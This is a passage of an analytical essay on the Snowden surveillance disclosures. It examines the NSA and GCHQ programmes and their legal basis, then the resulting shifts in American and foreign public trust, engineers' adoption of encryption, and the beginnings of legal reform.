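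The Guardian's reporters got nearly all of this right in their article, which is included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Guardian US*, a collection of the newspaper's prize-winning coverage. But they wrote that Verizon was handing over location data, which officials denied in the U.S. government's *Bulk Collection of Telephony Metadata Under Section 215* (2013), a white paper setting out the legal case for the programme. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had access to classified files. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) largely supports the denial. The board found that the NSA had once collected a limited amount of location data from mobile phones as a test, but had not used it for analysis. An area code could still show roughly where a landline caller was.

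The Guardian also referred to Verizon's customers in general, but the order named only the subsidiary that served businesses. Marketplace's *NSA collecting millions of Verizon Business phone records* (2013) made this clear the next day. The difference mattered little, because other companies had similar orders. The reporters could not tell whether the order was a single case, but the court had been renewing the programme about every ninety days since May 2006.

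The share of US call records that the NSA collected is less clear. PCLOB wrote that the records covered the calls of most Americans, but officials told the Washington Post in February 2014 that the agency was collecting less than 30 percent of call records, because it had trouble processing those from mobile phones. The two statements are compatible, since most people could appear in 30 percent of the records.

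*On the Bulk Collection of Tangible Things* (2014) points out that the press had reported the bulk collection of telephone metadata, and people had sued over it, well before June 2013. USA Today had described the programme in 2006. But in June 2013 the public saw a signed court order, which the government soon confirmed was genuine.

### Three hops from a suspect

NSA analysts had to start each search of the telephone records from a particular number, called a seed. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's orders. Analysts could then look up every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with those in turn. This method is called contact chaining, and each step is called a hop.

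If each telephone has 75 new contacts, as PCLOB assumed, the first hop from a single seed reaches 75 numbers, the second reaches 75 × 75 = 5,625, and the third reaches 75³ = 421,875, for a total of 427,575. Real chains would be smaller where friends share contacts, and larger where they pass through a number that thousands of people call, although technicians could remove such "high volume" numbers beforehand.

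In its white paper, the U.S. government stressed that fewer than 300 seeds met the standard in 2012 and that analysts could see only a "tiny fraction" of the stored records. But at PCLOB's rate, 300 seeds lead to more than 120 million phone numbers, so even a tiny fraction of five years of calls can involve a very large number of people.

The rules were also looser for the results of a search than for the search itself. From late 2012 the court let the NSA run chains automatically from every approved seed and put the results in a database called the "corporate store". Analysts could search this store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, even using numbers that were not under suspicion, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches. The NSA could also keep the results of searches beyond the five-year limit that applied to other records. The requirement of suspicion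 therefore protected callers only if they were more than three hops from every seed.

### How every call became "relevant"

The NSA had been collecting telephone metadata in bulk since late 2001, at first on President Bush's authority alone. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the agency was also intercepting international calls and emails without warrants. The telephone companies became uneasy about handing over records voluntarily, and government lawyers looked for a court order to compel them, settling on Section 215 as the legal basis.

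Congress was renewing that section at the time, and in March 2006 it began requiring the government to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Members argued in public over how tightly to limit the power, but nobody told the public that officials planned to use it to collect records of the whole country's calls. The surveillance court approved the plan in May.

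The government argued that the full set of telephone records was relevant to terrorism investigations because it was necessary to them. It reasoned that terrorists' calls were mixed in with billions of others, that investigators could not know in advance which calls mattered, and that contact chaining would find them only if the NSA already held all the records.

The white paper's argument has some basis, because courts do let investigators demand large collections of documents in which most pages turn out to be useless. The paper also proposed a limit, based on its claim that telephone records are valuable because they connect with one another. Medical or library records do not connect in this way, so the same argument would not necessarily let the government collect them in bulk.

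PCLOB replied that in every precedent the government cited, the facts of the case had limited the records demanded. Investigators who suspect a doctor of fraud, for example, may ask for that doctor's files. For the telephone programme, the government offered only two facts, that terrorists use telephones and that its method of analysis required everyone's records. If records become relevant because a useful search method needs all of them, the relevance requirement no longer limits what the government can collect. Two of the five members did not join the board's conclusion that the programme was unlawful, but the majority had the stronger argument on this point. The government's argument could also extend to emails and payments, which connect people too. The NSA had collected internet metadata in bulk with the court's approval from 2004 to 2011 on similar reasoning, and in November 2013 newspapers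 reported that the CIA was using Section 215 to collect records of international money transfers in bulk.

An opposing lawyer would have had other objections. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records, but under these orders the records went to the NSA. The orders also covered records of calls not yet made. A separate privacy statute barred telephone companies from giving the government customer records except in listed circumstances, and Section 215 orders were not among them. The government's 2006 memorandum discussed none of these problems, and officials raised the privacy statute with the court only in late 2008.

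No opposing lawyer was present. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the first application in a ten-page order without an opinion. By the time a judge first explained the legal reasoning in writing, in August 2013, fourteen judges had issued orders for the programme. Even then, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), the court heard argument only from Justice Department lawyers and evidence only from FBI and NSA staff, and sealed the transcript. The government told the judge that its updated legal analysis was not ready to present. It published the white paper on 9 August.

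The telephone companies could have challenged the orders, but none did before the leak, and their customers did not know the orders existed. In February 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and campaigners could not challenge Section 702 because they could not show that the government was intercepting their communications. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned for about two years that Americans would be "stunned" by the secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining what it was.

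### PRISM and "direct access"

On 6 June the Guardian and the Washington Post published extracts from a 41-slide NSA presentation about PRISM. It listed nine American internet services, beginning with Microsoft in 2007 and ending with Apple in 2012, and described "collection directly from the servers" of these providers. The data collected included emails, stored files, photographs and live chats. The Guardian concluded that the NSA could take what it liked without the companies' consent. Every company that replied to the newspaper denied knowing of such a programme.

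The NSA did not have free access to the servers. As PCLOB explained in a separate report in July 2014, the NSA chooses a "selector", such as an email address, that it believes a foreigner abroad is using. With the FBI as go-between, the government sends the selector to the company with a legally binding directive, and the company must hand over the messages sent to and from it. The slides contained strong hints of this arrangement. The Guardian's own article, in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, quoted a line saying that access was "100% dependent on ISP provisioning", meaning that the providers had to supply the data, and mentioned the FBI's role. The word "directly" was probably meant to distinguish PRISM from collection on cables, which a neighbouring slide described.

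The Guardian's second, potentially more alarming error was to write that the law allowed the NSA to target Americans who communicated with people abroad. Section 702 forbids the NSA to target Americans anywhere, though the agency does collect what they write to foreign targets. Neither party needs to be suspected of a crime, because the purpose is foreign intelligence in general.

The companies' denials were also incomplete. The companies received directives under Section 702 that they could not discuss, and some had set up secure electronic systems for delivering the data. They were right that they had not opened their servers, and they may well never have heard the name PRISM, which was internal to the government. But customers who read the denials could easily have concluded that the companies were delivering nothing.

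Unlike the telephone programme, PRISM was targeted, but it operated on a large scale. The NSA wrote 24,005 intelligence reports based on it in 2012, and the government later counted about 89,000 targets under Section 702 for 2013.

### Cables in America and Britain

Upstream collection works on data in transit. The companies that run the main American cables and switches must help the NSA pick out internet traffic that contains its selectors, such as a target's email address. In 2013 this included messages "about" a target, in which other people mentioned that address in the text. To find these messages, the NSA's equipment had to scan the contents of communications between people who were not targets.

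Upstream collection also picked up messages in bundles. When a webmail service sends a user's whole inbox to the screen, the equipment may receive it as one transaction, and if one message contains a selector, the NSA gets all of them. Judge John Bates of the surveillance court addressed this in an October 2011 opinion, which the government declassified in August 2013. He found that the NSA was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702, about 9 percent of them through upstream. He estimated that the upstream communications included tens of thousands of purely domestic messages, and ruled that the NSA's rules for handling the bundles violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The NSA changed the rules, and he approved the new ones.

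Estimates of upstream's size varied greatly because they measured different things. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2013 that the NSA's systems could reach about 75 percent of American internet traffic. The NSA said that it "touched" only 1.6 percent of the world's traffic, which described the volume of data it handled. That percentage was reassuringly low mainly because video and downloads make up so much of the total and email so little.

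GCHQ's Tempora, which the Guardian revealed on 21 June, stored the traffic before analysts searched it. According to the newspaper, GCHQ had attached equipment to more than 200 fibre-optic cables and could process data from at least 46 at once. It discarded bulky material such as film downloads, and kept the contents of the rest for three days and the metadata for thirty. Analysts searched this store with about 40,000 selectors chosen by GCHQ and 31,000 chosen by the NSA. The Guardian's most quoted figure, 21 petabytes a day, was the theoretical capacity of the cables, but many readers mistook it for the amount GCHQ collected. A parliamentary committee later wrote that GCHQ's bulk systems covered a very small percentage of the cables that make up the internet.

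Tempora depended on the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which let the foreign secretary sign a warrant for "external" communications, those with at least one end outside Britain, without naming a person or address. Charles Farr, a senior official, explained in 2014 that a Google search or a public Facebook post by someone in Britain could count as external because the company's servers were abroad. Parliament had passed the act before Facebook existed, and few people who read it would have guessed that it could be applied this way. According to the Guardian, GCHQ's lawyers had told American analysts that Britain had "a light oversight regime compared with the US".

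The Washington Post reported on 30 October that the NSA and GCHQ were copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's, in a joint programme called MUSCULAR. Google encrypted the connections between users and its network, but did not yet encrypt all of its internal traffic. An arrow and a smiley face on an NSA sketch marked where the encryption was removed. In one thirty-day period, collectors sent back 181 million new records, including both metadata and content.

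The NSA could already demand data from the same companies through PRISM, but only for selectors belonging to foreign targets. Outside the United States, it could collect in bulk under Executive Order 12333 without the surveillance court's involvement. The agency denied that it used the order to get around American law. Its director, Keith Alexander, denied having access to Google's servers, but the Post had reported a tap on the cables between them. The tap is well documented, because the slides included details of Google's internal data formats. However, the Post had inferred the legal authority from where the collection took place. We can also learn little from the count of 181 million records about how many people's messages anyone read.

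### Clapper's answer

James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, testified before the Senate intelligence committee on 12 March 2013. Wyden asked him whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans". Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden pressed him, he added, "Not wittingly", and said the agency might in some cases collect such data inadvertently. Six weeks later Judge Vinson signed the Verizon order, the latest renewal of a programme that had deliberately collected such data for years.

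Clapper gave several explanations after the leak. He told NBC in June that he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could, and that to him, collecting Americans' data would mean taking a book off a library shelf and opening it. In a letter to the committee later that month, he called his answer "clearly erroneous" and apologised. He wrote that he had been thinking about the content of communications and had not thought of Section 215.

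These accounts conflict, because Clapper could not have chosen the least untruthful answer if he had forgotten the programme. Wyden said he had sent the question to Clapper's office the day before and had afterwards invited him to correct the answer. Clapper's general counsel, Robert Litt, said that the question had surprised Clapper, and that his staff could not correct the record publicly because the programme was classified. Litt may be right that it was an honest slip. But Clapper could have offered to answer in a closed session, and his office left an answer it knew to be wrong on the public record for almost three months.

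### BULLRUN, Edgehill and SIGINT Enabling

The reports of 5 September described BULLRUN, the NSA's programme against encryption, and Edgehill, its counterpart at GCHQ. In a 2010 briefing, GCHQ staff reported that the NSA had spent a decade on an "aggressive, multi-pronged effort" to break widely used encryption, and that vast amounts of internet data the agencies had previously thrown away were now exploitable.

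The most specific evidence was a budget request for the SIGINT Enabling Project, for which the NSA wanted $254.9 million in 2013, compared with about $20 million a year for PRISM. The NSA used the project to work with American and foreign technology companies to "covertly influence and/or overtly leverage" the design of their products. Its listed aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and shaping the standards for public-key cryptography. According to the request, the changes made the systems exploitable by the NSA, while "to the consumer and other adversaries" their security remained intact. Counting consumers as adversaries may just have been careless wording, but the claim depends on the "nobody but us" assumption that no one else would find the weakness.

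GCHQ's Edgehill program began by targeting three major internet companies and 30 types of virtual private network. By 2015, the agency hoped to have broken the encryption of 15 companies and 300 private networks. It also had a team to recruit agents inside the telecommunications industry.

The documents therefore show that the agencies had a policy and a budget for weakening commercial security. They contain much less evidence about the results. The published pages did not identify the altered products, and the newspapers withheld some details after officials asked them not to publish. Edgehill's figures for 2015 were goals. "Influence" could mean anything from sabotaging a standard to arguing for a feature in a committee, and a company that helped "overtly" may have been obeying a lawful order. Dual_EC_DRBG is the only standard that the reporting specifically tied to the effort.

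No published document shows that the NSA had found a general way to defeat the mathematics underlying encryption, though many readers took the stories to mean that it had. The methods described included stealing keys, hacking computers and pressing companies for help. Snowden had told the Guardian's readers in June 2013 that properly implemented strong encryption was one of the few things they could rely on. Documents that Der Spiegel published at the end of 2014 support his claim, since they show NSA analysts failing to read messages protected by PGP, an email encryption program. The uncertainty was still harmful, because buyers who knew that some products were compromised could not find out which ones.

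### Lawful, briefed and supervised?

The agencies defended the programmes as lawful, known to Congress and supervised by a court. President Obama said on 7 June that members of Congress were "being fully briefed on these programs". This defence is strongest for PRISM and much weaker for the telephone records. Congress had authorised PRISM in a public statute and renewed that authority in December 2012, and a court reviewed the rules under which it operated.

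The U.S. government claimed in its white paper that it had made information about the telephone programme available to all members of Congress before they extended Section 215. PCLOB found that before the 2010 vote, members could read a five-page briefing paper in a secure room. They could not copy it or take their notes away, and most could not consult their own staff. Before the 2011 vote, the House intelligence committee did not offer the updated paper to the rest of the House. The briefing paper disclosed that the NSA obtained substantially all the call records of certain companies, but not that one search opened up the full calling records of everyone within two hops of the suspect. It also contained no legal analysis, so most members had no way to judge the legal theory, and voters were even less able to judge their representatives' decisions on the programme.

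The court's supervision did have some effect. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers learned that the NSA was automatically checking incoming call records against an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the standard of reasonable suspicion. They reported it to the court. The NSA said it had thought the court's restrictions applied only to "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity", and for about six months he made the agency get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search.

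PCLOB found no evidence of bad faith in these violations, and the government reported them itself. But they had gone on every day for more than two years, while officials gave the court inaccurate sworn descriptions of the system. Alexander told Walton that no single person at the NSA had a complete technical understanding of it. Walton concluded that the programme had never been properly designed to follow the court's rules, but he let collection continue because the government insisted that it was vital to national security. Two years later, Bates complained that upstream was the third case in less than three years in which the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about a major programme. The judges could be severe, but they depended on the agency they supervised for both the facts and the claim that its work was indispensable.

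The surveillance court did not supervise MUSCULAR or the weakening of encryption. Congress had some knowledge of the encryption work, because SIGINT Enabling was described in a budget request written for its committees. But oversight is a weak defence of how the NSA treated the engineers who built products on NIST's standards. They had relied on the agency's advice about what was secure, and none of the bodies that oversaw it was responsible for warning them.

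## Who lost trust in the agencies, and how far

How much trust the intelligence agencies lost after the Snowden disclosures depends on whose trust is meant. American voters, engineers, foreign customers and allied governments had relied on the agencies for different things, and only some of these groups could act on their distrust. Writers often claim that the disclosures destroyed trust in the agencies. In a 2020 report on public attitudes, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research institute, made the milder claim that they seriously challenged the agencies' public standing and democratic legitimacy. The Council also faulted President Obama and congressional leaders for doing too little to reassure people.

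### American opinion of the programmes

Polls in the first week of the affair seemed to contradict one another. Pew Research Center (2013), surveying with the Washington Post on 6–9 June, found that 56 percent of Americans thought it acceptable for the NSA to get "secret court orders" to track millions of people's calls in order to investigate terrorism. In a CBS News poll on 9–10 June, 58 percent disapproved of the government "collecting phone records of ordinary Americans". A day later, Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013) found that 53 percent disapproved and 37 percent approved of a programme described as compiling call logs and internet communications to investigate terrorism.

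The wording explains much of the gap. Pew mentioned courts, while CBS mentioned ordinary Americans. It is also easier to call a programme "acceptable" than to approve of it. Gallup asked those who disapproved whether such a programme could ever be right, and a group equal to 21 percent of the whole sample said it could. Adding them to the 37 percent who approved gives 58 percent, close to Pew's figure. So in June 2013 more than a third of Americans supported the collection, about a fifth disliked it but might have been persuaded, and roughly a third rejected it outright.

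Pew tracked opinion over time by repeatedly asking whether people approved of "the government's collection of telephone and internet data as part of anti-terrorism efforts". Respondents were evenly divided in mid-June 2013 (Pew Research Center, 2013). Support had fallen by the following January (Pew Research Center, *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public*, 2014) and had barely changed by the spring (Pew Research Center, *What Americans think about NSA surveillance, national security and privacy*, 2015).

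| Date of survey | Approve | Disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| 12–16 June 2013 | 48% | 47% |
| July 2013 | 50% | 44% |
| 15–19 January 2014 | 40% | 53% |
| Spring 2014 | 42% | 54% |

Approval held up through the first stories but fell during the six months of further revelations. Between June and January, it dropped from 60 to 43 percent among black Americans, from 60 to 40 percent among Hispanic Americans, and from 44 to 39 percent among white Americans. Obama announced changes to the programme on 17 January, in the middle of Pew's interviews, but half the country heard nothing about his speech, and approval was the same before and after it.

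### American opinion of the NSA itself

The NSA was more popular than its best-known programme. In autumn 2013, 54 percent of respondents had a favourable view of the agency, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In post-Snowden era, NSA maintains surprisingly favorable image*. Pew Research Center's *Most View the CDC Favorably; VA's Image Slips* (2015) found that 51 percent viewed it favourably and 37 percent unfavourably in January 2015. In late 2015 the favourable share was 52 percent, compared with 57 percent for the CIA and 68 percent for the FBI, according to Pew Research Center's *Ratings of federal agencies, Congress and the Supreme Court* (2015).

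Young people's answers show that views of Snowden and views of the NSA were only loosely related. In January 2014, Americans under 30 were the age group most likely to say that Snowden had served the public interest. A year later, 61 percent of under-30s viewed the NSA favourably, compared with 40 percent of those aged 65 and over. Someone can like an agency and also be glad to learn what it was doing. But these ratings can't show how much the first leaks hurt the NSA's reputation, because the comparison starts in autumn 2013, when the damage might already have been done.

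Party loyalty also affects the answers. Gallup asked a similar question in May 2006, after USA Today described the telephone programme, and found 43 percent in favour and 51 percent against, much as in 2013. Republicans were the more approving party in 2006, under George W. Bush, but in 2013, under Obama, they disapproved by 63 percent to 32, while Democrats approved by 49 to 40. Much of the trust in surveillance that pollsters record seems to be trust in the president. It is also hard to argue that Snowden turned the public against the programme, since a small majority already disapproved of it in 2006.

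Fear of terrorism could quickly move opinion back toward security. Since 2004, Pew has asked whether people worry more that anti-terrorism policy restricts civil liberties too much or that it protects the country too little. BuzzFeed News' *Americans Are Now More Concerned About The Government Spying On Them* reported that in July 2013 more people chose civil liberties for the first time, by 47 percent to 35. By January 2015, the month of the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo in Paris, more people again worried about too little protection, by 49 percent to 37.

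Support for surveillance without a warrant has been slower to return. The Associated Press and the research institute NORC asked Americans about it in 2011 and 2021. AP-NORC's *Opposition to U.S. government surveillance grows* (2021) reports that Americans had always opposed such monitoring of their own calls and emails, and that over the decade more of them had come to oppose it abroad too. By 2023, only 28 percent supported listening to foreign calls without a warrant and 44 percent opposed it, according to PBS's *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, says AP-NORC poll*. In the most recent poll, by Reuters/Ipsos in August 2026, 65 percent opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor citizens' electronic communications without a warrant, according to The Standard's *25 years after 9/11, Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* (2026).

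Snowden probably contributed to this change, but surveys ten years apart can't show how much. Over the same decade, memories of the September 11 attacks faded and many Republicans turned against the FBI over its investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

General confidence in the agencies is lukewarm. In AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023), 18 percent had a great deal of confidence in the people running them, 49 percent had some and 31 percent had hardly any. Yet in national surveys for the University of Texas, Slick, Nguyen and Busby found in 2023 and 2024 that most Americans considered the agencies vital and effective. In YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026), 29 percent trusted the NSA and 29 percent distrusted it. The FBI did slightly worse, and the CIA had 10 points more distrust than trust. In 2015, Pew had found both more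 popular than the NSA. YouGov and Pew asked different questions, so the reversal is only suggestive, but any special stigma the NSA acquired in 2013 seems to have faded.

### Did misreporting do the damage?

Many former officials blame the loss of trust on the way the story was told. Chris Inglis, who was the NSA's deputy director in 2013, made this case to TechSpective in 2026. He accepts that the agency collected vast amounts of metadata, but points out that it had no directory matching American telephone numbers to names. In his account, law, paperwork and audits limited the programmes, but this made a duller story than Snowden's scandalous one. He says the press and the public took the worst interpretation as fact and heard every explanation as a denial, so trust eroded faster than officials could repair it.

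Inglis has a point, because the first reports on PRISM wrongly suggested that the NSA had free access to companies' servers, and many people believed worse than the documents showed. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018), 27 percent thought the government had listened to their calls or read their emails.

But that is only about half the share who disapproved of the collection by January 2014. Most people had also told Gallup they disapproved, though its question described the compiling of logs and did not suggest that anyone was listening. Some popular suspicions were also correct. Pew found that 70 percent believed the government used the data for purposes other than fighting terrorism, and the NSA's analysts were allowed to search the "corporate store" of earlier results for any valid foreign intelligence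 purpose.

The political scientist Amy Zegart used a poll to test whether better-informed people were more approving of the NSA, as they should have been if misunderstanding were the main problem. She concluded in the Los Angeles Times' *The NSA's image problem* (2013) that "to know the NSA is not to love the NSA", and advised the agency to argue that its programmes were wise and effective instead of relying on transparency to win people over. Inglis also doesn't mention that James Clapper had told the Senate, three months before the leaks, that no such collection existed, which is one reason why explanations sounded like denials.

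### What people did differently

Behaviour might be a better test of lost trust than stated attitudes, which are easy to express. In Pew's survey of late 2014 and early 2015, 87 percent of Americans had heard of the programmes. Of these, 25 percent said they had changed how they used technology at least somewhat, and 34 percent said they had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. The steps were mostly small. Mary Madden, a Pew researcher, said in an interview carried by WGCU (2015) that 17 percent had changed their privacy settings on social media and 15 percent had avoided certain apps. Privacy settings do little to stop an agency that can get the data from the company. All these figures are self-reported.

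In *Chilling Effects* (2016), legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied what people actually read. He collected monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, chosen from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He then fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. Views dropped immediately by roughly 20 to 30 percent, depending on the calculation, and then began to trend downward after having been rising. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

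This method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the leaks. That is doubtful for articles on terrorism, because interest in them depends on the news. More people read these articles after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, shortly before the cut-off, so traffic would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Penney left the article on Hamas out of his main analysis because fighting in Gaza distorted its figures. His comparison groups rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic, but not a decline of interest in terrorism.

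Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker dealt with this problem better in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014. They collected Google's index of search volume for 282 terms in eleven countries, and had people rate each term by how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the US government and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out. After June 2013, searches for the "trouble" terms fell relative to the others, by roughly 2 percent in the early versions of the paper. Outside the United States, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too, which a news cycle about terrorism would not easily explain. But Google's index measures relative popularity and does not follow individuals, so it cannot show whether users gave up a subject or looked for it on another search engine.

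Sören Preibusch, a researcher at Microsoft, asked instead whether people began to protect themselves. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), he used Microsoft's search and browsing logs to track interest in the revelations and in privacy tools. Interest rose in June 2013 but soon subsided, and later revelations had little effect. His data covered only people who kept using Microsoft's products, and Microsoft was the first company on the PRISM slide, so he may have missed the most worried users.

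The three studies are compatible. A small number of people may have avoided risky subjects while very few learned to use encryption, which takes more effort than avoiding a link. None of the studies measures trust directly. People may keep "car bomb" out of their search history even if they think well of the NSA, or detest the agency but do nothing because they think resistance is pointless.

### Engineers

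Engineers, unlike other users, could change the products. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of mostly volunteer engineers, writes the protocols that computers use to communicate online. Its members discussed the leaks at a meeting in Vancouver in November 2013, and in May 2014 it published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, a short policy statement by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig.

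RFC 7258 defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance that gathers the content of communications or metadata about them. It calls this monitoring an attack, in the technical sense of behaviour that subverts what the communicating parties intend without their agreement. The term applies regardless of motive, because a government agency, an advertiser and a criminal can use the same techniques, and a protocol can't distinguish between them. RFC 7258 therefore requires designers of new protocols to consider pervasive monitoring and be ready to justify their decisions. It doesn't require them to defeat it in every case, and accepts that the realistic aim is often to make it more expensive.

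Before 2013, many engineers saw the NSA mainly as a source of advice on keeping attackers out. RFC 7258's definition of an attacker plainly covers Tempora and upstream collection, though the document does not name the NSA. Engineers showed similar distrust in international votes on ciphers the NSA had designed.

Encryption by default then spread fast. In Mozilla's Firefox statistics, the encrypted share of page loads rose from less than a third in 2014 to more than half in early 2017 and 81 percent in early 2020. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones in a way that it could not undo itself. In 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, for about a billion users. Encrypting web pages makes them much harder to read from a cable, but it doesn't prevent collection through PRISM, because the company at the other end still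 holds the data. End-to-end encryption keeps the content from the company as well.

In 2016 Clapper complained that the Snowden leaks had brought forward the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. He was citing an NSA projection whose method the agency has not published. Individual companies provide better evidence of the leaks' effect. Google had already planned to encrypt the links between its data centres, and sped up the work after June 2013. Yahoo made encryption the default for its email in January 2014, four years after Gmail.

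Other causes would have pushed websites towards encryption even without the leaks. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep showed that anyone in a café could take over other customers' unencrypted accounts. Let's Encrypt has given away the certificates that websites need for encryption since 2015, and the organisation behind it was incorporated in May 2013, the month before the first Snowden story. Google began ranking encrypted sites slightly higher in 2014, and from 2018 its browser labelled all unencrypted ones "not secure". The leaks very likely sped up the move to encryption and gave security staff an argument to use on managers who objected to the cost. But nobody can say by how many years, because there is no way to observe what would have happened without them.

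### Customers abroad

The best-known forecast of commercial losses came from Daniel Castro, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In August 2013 he estimated that American cloud computing companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He started from existing market forecasts and assumed that foreign competitors would take 10 percent of the American companies' business abroad for the lower estimate, and 20 percent for the higher. He based the 10 percent figure on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. An analyst at the research firm Forrester soon suggested that the total could reach $180 billion.

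Revenue at Amazon's cloud division rose after the leaks, from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. Castro had predicted that customers would move to foreign rivals, but in Europe, where the anger was greatest, local providers' share of the cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022, according to Synergy Research Group. These figures do not strictly refute him, because American companies might have grown even faster without the leaks.

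Some individual losses are well documented. In June 2014 the German government said it would end a contract with Verizon, citing the relationship between foreign intelligence agencies and companies. The cause of other losses is less certain. In December 2013 Brazil chose Swedish fighter aircraft over Boeing's in a $4.5 billion deal. A Brazilian official told Reuters anonymously that the NSA had ruined the deal for the Americans, but the government's stated reasons were performance, cost and technology sharing. Cisco reported sharp falls in orders from several large emerging markets in autumn 2013, but those economies were also slowing.

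A Microsoft service in Germany suggests how much customers would pay for protection. From 2016, Microsoft sold cloud services from German data centres where a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to the data, so that an American order to Microsoft would not be enough to obtain it. The service cost more than the ordinary one and had fewer features. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

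### Germany and Brazil

In October 2013 Der Spiegel reported that the NSA had targeted German chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. She called this a grave breach of trust. *The World's Second Oldest Profession* (Dover, 2014) notes that Obama had made matters worse in July by saying that he would call Merkel if he wanted to know what she was thinking. He had either not been candid or not known about the targeting. Polls that autumn showed that German confidence in the United States as an ally had fallen by about 14 points in three months, and that 92 percent of Germans favoured a treaty against mutual spying.

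Dover nevertheless expected diplomatic relations to survive largely intact, and called much of the European response hypocritical. France, Germany and Spain summoned American ambassadors while running capable spy services of their own, some of which had worked with the NSA. He also thought the protests were partly a bargaining tactic, since Europe was negotiating a trade agreement with Washington at the time.

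He turned out to be mostly right. Germany expelled the CIA's chief in Berlin in July 2014, a rare step between allies, but it never got its treaty. A parliamentary inquiry then embarrassed the government by showing that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA spy on European targets and had itself spied on allies. The agencies kept working together. European courts later did more than European governments to restrict what American companies could do with Europeans' data.

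Brazil, which had fewer intelligence ties to protect, protested more loudly. Brazilian television reported in September 2013 that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff's communications and on the state oil company, Petrobras, spying that was hard to explain as counterterrorism. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington planned for October and told the United Nations General Assembly that the spying violated international law. Brazil and Germany then sponsored a non-binding resolution on privacy in the digital age, which the assembly adopted without a vote that December. Brazil's parliament passed an internet rights law in 2014, but only after dropping a proposal to let the government require companies to store Brazilians' data in the country. Rousseff made her visit to Washington in June 2015.

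Public opinion abroad shifted in the same selective way as opinion in the United States. In Pew's surveys, the share of Germans who thought the American government respected its own people's freedoms fell from 81 percent in 2013 to 58 percent in 2014, and the share of Brazilians fell from 76 to 51 percent. Yet Germans' general opinion of the United States hardly changed.

### A securitization reading

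Securitization theory distinguishes accepting a threat from accepting a measure against it. Most Americans went on accepting the threat. In Pew's 2014–15 survey, 82 percent thought it acceptable to monitor suspected terrorists' communications, while 57 percent thought it unacceptable to monitor those of American citizens. Officials had never openly asked the public to consent to bulk collection, so it isn't quite right to say that the public withdrew its consent. When newspapers described the programme in 2006, a small majority disapproved, and in 2013 the public had a second chance to refuse it, with better evidence.

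The theory works less well for the allied governments. Under the theory, public statements show whether an audience has accepted a claim, and Merkel's and Rousseff's statements were clear rejections. But Germany's intelligence service had privately accepted the American view of the threat long before, and continued to act on it. For such an audience, continued actions are better evidence of consent than public statements.

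The engineers refused consent and also began to count the NSA's methods as attacks, although the agency had been one of the authorities that told them what to guard against. Moghior argues that treating the revelations as a security threat shaped later cybersecurity policy in the United States and the European Union. RFC 7258 looks like a similar case, with the agency as the threat, but the IETF did not declare an emergency or take exceptional powers, which the theory behind Moghior's argument would expect. It followed its normal procedures and added one more kind of attacker to those that designers already had to consider.

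This kind of distrust lasts longer than a drop in poll ratings. In 2018 the IETF published TLS 1.3, a version of the web's main security protocol that dropped an older way of agreeing on keys. Under the old method, an agency that had recorded years of traffic and later obtained a server's private key could decrypt all of it. Some banks asked to keep the method so they could inspect traffic on their own networks, but the working group refused.

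## Reforms of surveillance law and oversight from 2013 to 2021

Legal reform required a president, a legislature or a court to act, whereas engineers who distrusted the NSA could rewrite their protocols without anyone's permission. The agencies' defenders said the surveillance had saved lives, and much of the early argument over reform was about whether it had.

### Fifty-four plots

On 18 June 2013 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the House intelligence committee that Section 702 and the telephone records had supplied "critical leads to help prevent over 50 potential terrorist events". President Obama said in Berlin that the two programs had averted at least 50 threats. A week later Alexander put the number at 54.

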